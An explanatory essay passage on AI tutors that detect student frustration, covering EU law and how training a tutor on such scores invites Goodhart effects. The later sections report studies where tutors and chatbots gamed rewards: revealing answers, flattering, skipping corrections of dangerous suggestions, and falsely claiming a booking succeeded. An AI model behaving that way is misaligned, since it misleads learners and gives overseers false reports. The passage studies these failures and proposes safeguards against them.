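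The same trial shows how emotional support could make a detector's results misleading. Pupils with the gentler version asked for 42% fewer hints per step, so a detector that relied on hint requests would probably have rated them less frustrated. But they had made less progress and were still on drag-and-drop exercises, while the others had typically begun typing their own equations. They may have needed fewer hints because their steps were easier.

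Another trial, by Diordiev, Stenberdt and Makransky (2026), compared ChatGPT with two chatbots that helped 144 high school students plan and monitor their own learning. One of the two also offered emotional support. According to Stanford SCALE, knowledge improved in all three groups, and the changes between the immediate test and a later one did not differ significantly between the groups. More encouragingly, *Decoding Student Minds (2025)* cites an experiment in which combining emotional support with help in the subject improved both learning and well-being.

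Kind words alone may do little for understanding. In the StudyChat conversations, Sharmin and colleagues found no detectable link between encouraging or sympathetic language in the tutor's reply and whether a confused student understood more in the next message. They note that such language could still affect persistence or trust over time, which can't be seen in one message.

MathBuddy responds to the emotions it detects, and Kar and colleagues report that this improved its "win rate" by 23 points. But the win rate measures the quality of the tutor's replies, not what students learned, and an empathetic reply can still leave a student unable to solve an equation.

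### What a flag can do to a student

A false alarm can harm a student in ways that a precision figure doesn't measure. A teacher who keeps seeing the same name on a list of frustrated students may start to give that student easier work. The student then learns less and falls behind, which seems to confirm the teacher's judgement. A label such as "at risk of burnout" could still come up in conversations about exams or placements long after the bad month that led to it. A school can limit these harms by deleting flags after the lesson and keeping them out of students' files.

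Correct flags can be unwelcome too. In *AI Sensing and Intervention in Higher Education*, Han, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed 132 Australian university students videos of imaginary systems. Some systems used a camera to track students' attention from their gaze or emotions from their faces, and others used no sensing. Help came from either the software or a teacher.

The students liked the idea of well-targeted help but disliked being monitored by cameras that tracked their eyes or analysed their faces. They also preferred a hint from the software to a visit from the teacher, partly because they wanted to control their own learning and partly because a visit could embarrass them in front of others. An alert to a teacher may therefore do less good than its designers expect, even when the student really is frustrated. That would make b smaller in the formula, so the flags would have to be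 more accurate.

The students ranked autonomy and privacy highest among six ethical concerns, followed by transparency, accuracy, fairness and benefits for learning. A more accurate detector would therefore not answer their main objections. However, the students were reacting to videos rather than to a system they had used, and all the sensing used cameras. They might object less to a tutor that analysed only their answers and messages, or they might object more if they had thought of those messages as private.

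Han and colleagues also cite research suggesting that students who feel watched may change their behaviour to please or deceive the system. This would be easy with an LLM tutor, because a student who learns that angry messages bring a teacher to the desk can type politely while still angry. The flags would then miss the students who most wanted to keep their feelings private, and the tutor would lose complaints it could have used to give better explanations.

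Giving students some control could reduce these problems. Jung (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Affective Chatbots for Online Learning*, found that 38 online learners varied widely in how they responded to emotional support, and no single approach suited them all. In a later evaluation, 88% of the 25 participants preferred a design that let students share control of the support with the AI over one that did not adapt. Han and colleagues recommend letting students trigger help themselves and giving them private feedback before a teacher gets involved. An "I'm stuck" button avoids the false alarms that come from inferring frustration, though it will miss students too discouraged or too proud to press it.

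### The European Union's ban

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and education institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies regardless of how students feel about these systems, and it covers companies that sell them for this purpose as well as schools that use them. Fines for companies can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Han and colleagues describe facial emotion recognition in schools as "high-risk" under the Act, but that category is for systems that are legal if they meet certain requirements.

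Lawmakers justified the ban partly by citing doubts about the science. In the Act's preamble, they note that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and that even one person does not always express them the same way. Barrett and her co-authors make much the same objection to reading emotions from faces.

Article 5(1)(f) does not mention any particular kind of data. But in its February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, the European Commission reads it together with the Act's definition of emotion recognition, which covers only inferences from biometric data. These are data about a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as their face or voice. On this reading, the ban covers software that infers emotions from how a person types, but not software that infers them from the content of written text.

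An LLM tutor in a European school may therefore label "I hate this" as frustration, but it may not infer frustration from a student's typing rhythm or, if students speak to it, from their tone of voice. Analysing a transcript of what they said would probably be allowed. The status of click logs is less clear. A count of hint requests does not look much like biometric data, but the pauses between actions are closer to typing rhythm, and many detectors use both. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle such questions.

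The Commission interprets the exceptions narrowly. The medical exception covers uses such as approved medical devices, but not the monitoring of general well-being. The guidelines give a system for detecting burnout or depression in an educational institution as an example of what remains banned. A university could not defend a webcam-based burnout detector by arguing that it wanted to help its students. Adults may choose to use an emotion-sensing language-learning app at home, but a school may not require its students to use it.

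Whether the ban applies depends on the type of data, not on how accurate the score is or how much harm it could do. A posture detector is banned in a school even if it only makes a hint button brighter, but a burnout score calculated from chat messages may fall outside the ban even if nobody has tested it. Such a score would still come under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. An estimate that a named student is burned out may count as health data even if it is wrong, and a school may process health data only under stricter conditions than ordinary records.

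## What happens when a tutor is trained to improve the score

When a developer uses a frustration score to choose between versions of a tutor, the score affects everyone who uses the tutor afterwards, whereas a score that triggers a hint affects one student for a few minutes. The score has then become a target, so changes that lower measured frustration will tend to stay in the product whether or not they help anyone.

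### How a score becomes a target

In the simplest case, an A/B test, the developer randomly assigns students to two versions of the tutor and keeps the one whose students score lower on frustration. A single test selects only weakly for low scores, but a company that keeps the winner every fortnight makes 26 such choices a year.

*Learning to Prompt* (Chang, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that picks one of 20 prompts (sets of instructions) for an LLM tutor used by Dutch high-school students. After each conversation, a language model checks for 14 features, such as whether the student's answers were mostly correct and whether the tutor adapted to the student's level. The score is a weighted sum of these features, and the program learns which prompts raise it most in each subject.

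Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The tutor works through the same problem several times, usually with a second language model playing the student. Software scores each conversation, and the training algorithm adjusts the tutor to make the replies in high-scoring conversations more likely. After many rounds, the tutor may teach in ways that no developer wrote or approved. Some rewards already cover feelings. In *PEARL* (2026), a judge model rates a tutor's conversations on several dimensions, including emotional support. The reward also includes a penalty based on the number of turns.

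### Rewarding a reply by the student's next message

A single score for a conversation doesn't show which replies helped. A developer could instead reward each reply according to what the student writes next. Two 2026 studies of the StudyChat conversations suggest what such a reward would favour, although neither used one to train a tutor.

*When LLM Tutoring Responses Work* (Abrar, Sharmin and Barmaki, 2026) used a language model to label the style of each tutor reply and the student's next message. A message counted as productive if, for example, the student continued the task or asked a meaningful follow-up question, and as unresolved if the student was still stuck on the same problem. Subtracting the unresolved rate from the productive rate gives a simple reward.

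| Style of the tutor's reply | Next message productive | Next message unresolved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the student's work | 82.4% | 1.4% | 81.0 |
| Explanation before the answer | 79.5% | 2.7% | 76.8 |
| Step-by-step guidance | 78.0% | 3.2% | 74.8 |
| Writing code | 78.1% | 5.4% | 72.7 |
| Hint | 76.9% | 5.8% | 71.1 |
| Diagnosing a bug | 74.8% | 11.6% | 63.2 |
| Direct answer | 62.7% | 8.9% | 53.8 |

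This reward would discourage bare answers, but it would slightly favour writing the student's code over giving a hint. A student who pastes in the finished code and asks for the next function is continuing the task, so this could count as productive.

The reward would also discourage diagnosing bugs. Students with bugs probably have harder problems to begin with, so the low figure doesn't show that diagnosis is unhelpful. An algorithm trained on these logs could still learn to avoid it. Comparing several replies to the same message would prevent this mistake. That is easy with a simulated student, but a real student sees only one reply.

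Sharmin and colleagues looked only at what happened after a confused message. Students showed confusion again 25.8% of the time and understanding 11.7%. With a reward of +1 for understanding and −1 for renewed confusion, the average would be −0.14 per reply. However, the study's measure of understanding includes students who move to a new topic without showing confusion. The tutor would get the same reward when a student writes "now I get it" as when a student gives up and asks about something else. The researchers acknowledge that some of these students may have disengaged or put the difficulty off.

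The analysis excludes 194 of the 1,912 confused messages because they were the last in their conversation, so it misses students who left while confused. If students had closed the chat in 100 of the 443 cases where they showed confusion again, the average reward would have improved from −0.14 to −0.09 without anyone understanding more. Scoring a departure as zero would not solve the problem, because zero is still better than the −1 for showing confusion again.

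### Selecting for an imperfect score

Even a score with none of these loopholes will improve faster than the thing it stands for. Reverse the frustration score so that higher means calmer. Suppose that, across possible versions of a tutor, this score and students' well-being both follow standard bell curves, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and have a correlation of r. Then:

well-being = r × score + √(1 − r²) × other influences

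The other influences also follow a standard bell curve and are unrelated to the score, so they average zero whatever the score is. So if the developer selects a version that scores p standard deviations above average, the expected well-being is r × p.

If the correlation between the score and student well-being is 0.2, a tutor version that scores two standard deviations above average has an expected well-being only 0.4 standard deviations above average. With a correlation of 0.5, the expected well-being is 1.0 standard deviation above average. Because other influences on well-being still vary, the chance that students are worse off than with an average version is about 34% in the first case and 12% in the second.

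The winning score rises as the developer tries more versions, but with diminishing returns. The table assumes that the developer measures each version's score exactly and keeps the version that scores highest.

| Versions compared | Expected score of the best | Expected well-being if r = 0.2 | Expected well-being if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.37 | 0.93 |
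| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.65 | 1.62 |

If the score has a correlation of 0.2 with well-being, a company that picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 versions would report an improvement of 3.24 standard deviations, five times the expected gain in well-being. A correlation of 0.2 is not especially pessimistic, given that the two frustration detectors in *Says Who?* had a correlation of only 0.16.

The r in this formula is the correlation across versions of the tutor, whereas researchers usually measure correlations across students. The two can have opposite signs. Students who know more may be both calmer and more successful, which would produce a positive correlation across students. But if the version of the tutor that keeps students calmest does their work for them, the correlation across versions could be negative.

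In this model, a higher score always means higher expected well-being as long as r is positive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive the equivalent result in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* for a proxy that equals the true goal plus independent, well-behaved noise, so optimising such a proxy wastes effort but never does harm.

### How training can make students worse off

The formula describes choosing among versions of a tutor that differ in ordinary ways, but training can produce versions unlike any of them. Suppose a tutor can lower measured frustration either by explaining better or by giving the answer. One unit of better explanation lowers frustration by 1 point and raises scores on a later test by 1 point. One unit of answer-giving lowers frustration by 3 points, because the student is no longer stuck, but lowers test scores by 1 point.

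The existing versions have a standard deviation of 1 unit in how well they explain, but only 0.2 units in how often they give answers, because all their prompts forbid giving answers. If the two vary independently, the correlation between lower frustration and higher test scores is 0.74. An analyst who found this correlation would reasonably conclude that the frustration score was an excellent proxy.

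Reinforcement learning makes the largest changes to whatever raises the reward most. If both kinds of change are equally easy to make, the algorithm will add 3 units of answer-giving for each unit of better explanation. Frustration will then fall by 1 + 9 = 10 points, and test scores will fall by 3 − 1 = 2 points. Based on the existing versions, the analyst would have expected test scores to rise by about 6.5 points.

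These numbers are invented, and giving answers may not always be such an easy way to calm students. In StudyChat, Abrar and colleagues found that highly confused students repeated the same issue after 10.3% of direct answers and 5.3% of other replies. But the human tutors in the Eedi trial often stepped in because constant questions had frustrated a student, and giving the answer is one way to end the questions.

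Training can also do harm when the score occasionally makes enormous errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that optimising a measure can become useless, or even damage the goal, if extreme errors are much more common than under a bell curve. A tutor's score could have errors like this. Most changes in wording would shift measured frustration slightly, but a version that answered every question at once, or persuaded students to log off, could bring measured frustration close to zero. The more versions a developer tries, the more likely it is that the best-scoring one will be one of these.

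### Other ways to lower the score

Giving answers is only one of several ways to reduce measured frustration without making students better off.

| What the tutor does | Why measured frustration falls | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the answer | The student is no longer stuck | A test on a new problem without the tutor |
| Sets easier problems | The student makes fewer errors | A record of problem difficulty, and the same test for everyone |
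| Praises wrong work | The student believes they have succeeded | Comparing the praise with a teacher's marks |
| Ends sessions early | There is less time to get frustrated | The share of students who finish the work |
| Discourages complaints | Angry messages disappear from the chat | An anonymous survey outside the tutor |
| Drives frustrated students away | They drop out of the average | Counting everyone who started |

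Some of these changes are hard to tell apart from good teaching. Easier problems, for example, can be what a struggling student needs. In the Dutch trial, among conversations of at least five turns, those with the adaptive tutor were about three turns shorter, though length did not differ significantly across all conversations. Chang and colleagues interpret the shorter conversations as greater efficiency, but the students could have understood sooner or given up sooner.

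These are all examples of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

In regressional Goodhart, the effect described by the formula r × p, selecting for an imperfect score also selects for its errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that this is the easiest kind of Goodhart effect to deal with, since one can allow for the errors statistically. A developer who knows r can lower their estimate of the real improvement accordingly.

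Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a system into conditions where the earlier relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Among ordinary tutors, fewer complaints may go with better explanations, but once a tutor has been trained until almost nobody complains, the few remaining differences in complaints may have nothing to do with explanations. This kind of failure is harder to anticipate because the system may behave well until training has changed it a great deal.

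Causal Goodhart arises when a developer changes something that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. Frustrated students may ask for more hints, but hiding the hint button would not make them calmer. The score that Chang and colleagues used has this weakness. They set its weights using correlations with experts' ratings of 138 conversations, and showing curiosity received a weight of −0.161. Perhaps students in those conversations asked "why" mostly when the lesson was going badly. A tutor trained on the score would still score higher by discouraging such questions.

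In adversarial Goodhart, someone with a different aim exploits the measure. A company whose contract depends on low frustration might choose a detector that rarely finds any. A capable enough model might also learn to influence the students whose reactions determine its reward.

### What happened when researchers trained tutors

Nobody seems to have trained a tutor to lower a frustration score and then measured the effect on real students. The closest experiments trained tutors with other rewards, used simulated students, or both.

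*From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) describes a tutor that was rewarded when a simulated student could solve a mathematics problem after discussing it. The student could still see the conversation, so the tutor could succeed by stating the solution. Before training, the tutor gave away the solution in 29.3% of conversations. After training on the student's success alone, it did so in 89.5%. Training also improved the measure it rewarded. The student's success rate rose by 36.2 percentage points over a conversation with the trained tutor, compared with 11.3 points with the original.

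The researchers then subtracted a penalty from the reward when judge models found that the tutor had revealed the answer or been unhelpful. With a penalty of 0.75, the tutor gave away 10.6% of solutions, and the student's success rate still rose by 25.3 points. The result supports the invented example because training exploited the easiest route to reward until the researchers penalised it. But the tutor was rewarded for the student's success rather than calm, and the student was a language model that can't get frustrated.

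Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, tried to remove the tutor's incentive to give away the solution. Their simulated student had to solve a new version of the problem while seeing only its own messages from the conversation, so stating the solution should be of little use. The researchers also withheld the reward from any conversation in which the tutor gave away the solution or said something false.

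The tutor gave away the solution in 61% of conversations without these two rules and 31% with them. The student learned about equally well in both cases, by the researchers' measure (0.23 and 0.25). Giving the answer no longer raised the tutor's reward, but it didn't lower it either, so training did not eliminate the habit. This suggests that a better test isn't enough if a bad habit has no effect on the reward. The comparison used one training run per version, with the smallest of the four models, so the exact percentages could easily change.

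*ClinTutor-R1* (2025), a system that teaches groups of simulated medical students to diagnose patients, comes closest to rewarding a tutor for students' feelings. The paper reports that early rewards emphasising friendliness or the mood of the conversation could make the tutor too agreeable. It sometimes softened or skipped a correction when a student suggested something dangerous. When the reward emphasised reaching the right diagnosis, the tutor learned to reveal it too soon.

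This is direct evidence that rewarding pleasant conversation can make a tutor worse at correcting mistakes. The evidence is limited, however, because the paper gives no figures for how often this happened and no comparison with the same tutor trained without the friendliness reward.

The Dutch trial involved real students, but its score measured the quality of a conversation, not frustration. In simulation, the program that chose prompts scored 0.694, and two fixed prompts scored 0.647 and 0.640. In 656 conversations with 359 students, the program scored 0.565 and the tutor's usual prompt scored 0.569. The improvement disappeared even though the researchers had adjusted the score to make simulated and real conversations more comparable.

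With further training on real conversations, the program came to favour a prompt called Coach, which tells the tutor to start every reply with brief praise or acknowledgement. Coach averaged 0.622 over 45 conversations, compared with 0.568 for the usual prompt, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. Praise may have encouraged students to work harder, or it may just have produced conversations that the judge model scored higher. Students' accuracy on later exercises can't show which explanation is right. It was 76% after high-scoring conversations and 70% after low-scoring ones, but with only 56 observations, a difference of that size could easily be chance.

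### Evidence from other language models

Research on chatbots provides more evidence about optimising proxies, but it applies to tutors only by analogy. Chatbot developers often train a "reward model" to predict which of two replies people will prefer, then train the chatbot to score well on it. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known experiment on optimising against reward models in 2022. Asking people to judge replies at every stage would be expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised a chatbot to score well on those.

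The smaller model's score kept rising, while the "true" score rose at first and then fell. When the researchers generated n replies and picked the one with the best proxy score, the true score followed this curve:

true score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the selected replies have moved from what the original model would write, and α and β depend on the quality of the reward model. The true score peaks at d = α / (2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α / β, so going twice as far as the best point removes the whole gain. Reinforcement learning produced a similarly shaped curve.

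*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same problem with methods that train the chatbot directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how far a chatbot can safely be optimised with a given amount of data. The best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the permitted change in the chatbot. If data is the limiting factor, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 22%.

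Frustration scores are a worrying training target because the detectors that produce them are trained on so little data. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Frustration detectors have typically had only slightly more labels than that, and few of those labels show frustration. The threshold may not apply to detectors, since they learn from labels rather than comparisons. Still, a detector that is good enough to compare two exercises could fail quickly when a tutor is trained to improve its score.

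In these experiments the proxy was a fixed model, so the chatbot could exploit its errors but could not influence anyone. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied training on ratings from simulated users, whose reactions depended on what the chatbot told them. In one scenario, the chatbot's attempt to book a ticket failed. Users tended to give a bad rating if it admitted this, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. A tutor trained to avoid complaints could similarly learn to tell a student that a wrong answer was fine.

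In another scenario, the chatbot acted as a therapist to users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. It learned to encourage the users who would reward this and give sensible advice to the rest, even when only 2% of users were susceptible. It could identify the susceptible users because background information portrayed some users as gullible and others as independent. Students also differ in ways that a tutor can detect. If a tutor learned to flatter only the least confident 2%, average results across all students would hardly change.

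These users were simulated, and the researchers chose situations in which they expected problems. A milder case involved real users. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The update had done well in A/B tests, though some expert testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off.

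*RLVER* (2025) rewarded a language model for improving a simulated user's emotional state during a conversation. The model's score on a test of emotional support rose from 13.3 to 79.2, and it largely kept its ability in mathematics and programming, so rewarding emotional improvement doesn't have to make a model less capable. But the test also relied on simulated emotions, so the result doesn't show that real people would feel better. A tutor trained this way may also stop asking students to solve problems, even if it can still solve them itself.

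### Why leaving frustration out is also risky

A developer who ignores frustration still has to choose another target for training. If the company is paid according to use, the target is likely to be engagement, which a tutor can increase by dragging lessons out. If the target is test scores, training doesn't penalise a tutor that students dread using. Goodhart's law applies to these proxies too.

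Macina and colleagues trained a tutor with a reward for learning, and the share of its teaching moves that asked students to justify their reasoning rose from 9.0% to 21.8%. Encouragement remained rare, at 2.0%. The tutor also stopped setting independent work entirely, because independent practice helps over many problems and the reward covered only one. Macina and colleagues suggest that future rewards should include more than learning.

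In the earlier example, suppose the reward is the test score plus w times the fall in frustration. One unit of better explanation then adds 1 + w to the reward, and one unit of answer-giving adds −1 + 3w. If w is below one-third, giving answers lowers the reward, so training will reduce answer-giving. If w is above one-third, giving answers raises the reward. A small weight on frustration can therefore help a tutor choose the less frustrating of two equally effective explanations, but a large one brings back the original problem of rewarding the tutor for giving answers.

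Nobody knows where the threshold is. It depends on how well the test measures learning and on which shortcuts the tutor finds. Every extra component can introduce a new shortcut, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). There is a reasonable case for giving frustration a minor role alongside a good measure of learning, but very little for making it the main target.

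### How well the safeguards work

Developers can keep some measures out of training and use them only to check the result. In the experiments by Macina and colleagues, four versions of the tutor had almost the same simulated learning gain, between 0.23 and 0.25. A separate model, not used in the reward, rated their teaching quality, with scores ranging from 5.25 to 7.92. Without those scores, the researchers could have concluded that the four tutors were equally good.

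The separate measure has to be able to detect the right problem. Williams and colleagues found that standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to distinguish their manipulative chatbots from the originals. The measure also stops being an independent check if the developer keeps retraining the tutor until the result looks good, because training twenty versions and keeping the best one means selecting on that measure.

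Testing students without the tutor is the best protection against a tutor giving away answers, because students can't hand in the tutor's work as their own. The test should use new problems and include students who stopped using the tutor. Such a test is hard to carry out. In the Dutch trial, only about one conversation in five led to a practice exercise. If the students who skip the exercise learned least, comparing only the rest will make the tutor look better than it is.

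Delayed surveys can detect harms that develop slowly or that students don't notice at the time. A student who enjoyed being told that everything was correct may feel differently after the exam. The difficulty is that surveys need many students. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two versions, a developer needs roughly:

students per version = 16 / (difference in standard deviations)²

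Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations would take about 1,600 answers per version. If 30% of students respond, the developer would have to survey more than 5,000 students per version, and the least happy may be the least likely to answer. If a tutor harmed 2% of students by one standard deviation, the average would fall by only 0.02 standard deviations, and detecting that would take about 40,000 answers per version. Looking separately at students with low confidence or low marks would be a better way to find such harm than relying on the average.

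Another common safeguard penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Gao and colleagues found that this had much the same effect as stopping training early, and did not improve the true score for a given amount of change. Stopping early is useful if training helps at first and does harm later. In the answer-giving example, however, test scores fall from the first step, so a limit that allowed only a tenth of the change would still allow a tenth of the harm. Gao and colleagues also point out that a very small, well-targeted change can alter a model's behaviour substantially. Adding the answer to the end of an otherwise unchanged explanation might be such a change.

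Firm rules can be more effective when a judge can recognise violations. The two rules in *The Assistance Dilemma* halved the rate at which the tutor gave away solutions. *ClinTutor-R1* heavily penalised unsafe medical content and badly structured replies, and violations fell from between 8% and 12% of replies early in training to below 2%. But when Williams and colleagues used language models to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot sometimes learned subtler forms of manipulation. "Never reveal the final answer" is fairly easy to check, but "never flatter" is much harder because deserved praise and flattery can use the same words.

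The safest option is to use the frustration score as an alarm instead of a reward. The developer keeps the score out of training and out of routine choices between versions. Nothing then directly rewards the tutor for exploiting the detector's errors, so the score should stay informative for longer. If measured frustration jumps after an update, someone reads a sample of conversations and talks to students before deciding what to change.

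An alarm should also go off when frustration falls suddenly. If it halves but students do no better on independent tests, the tutor may have started giving answers, or the frustrated students may have left. Some pressure to improve the score also remains as long as people care about it. A product manager whose bonus depends on the alarm staying off will find ways to keep it off, and may well choose the same shortcuts an algorithm would.
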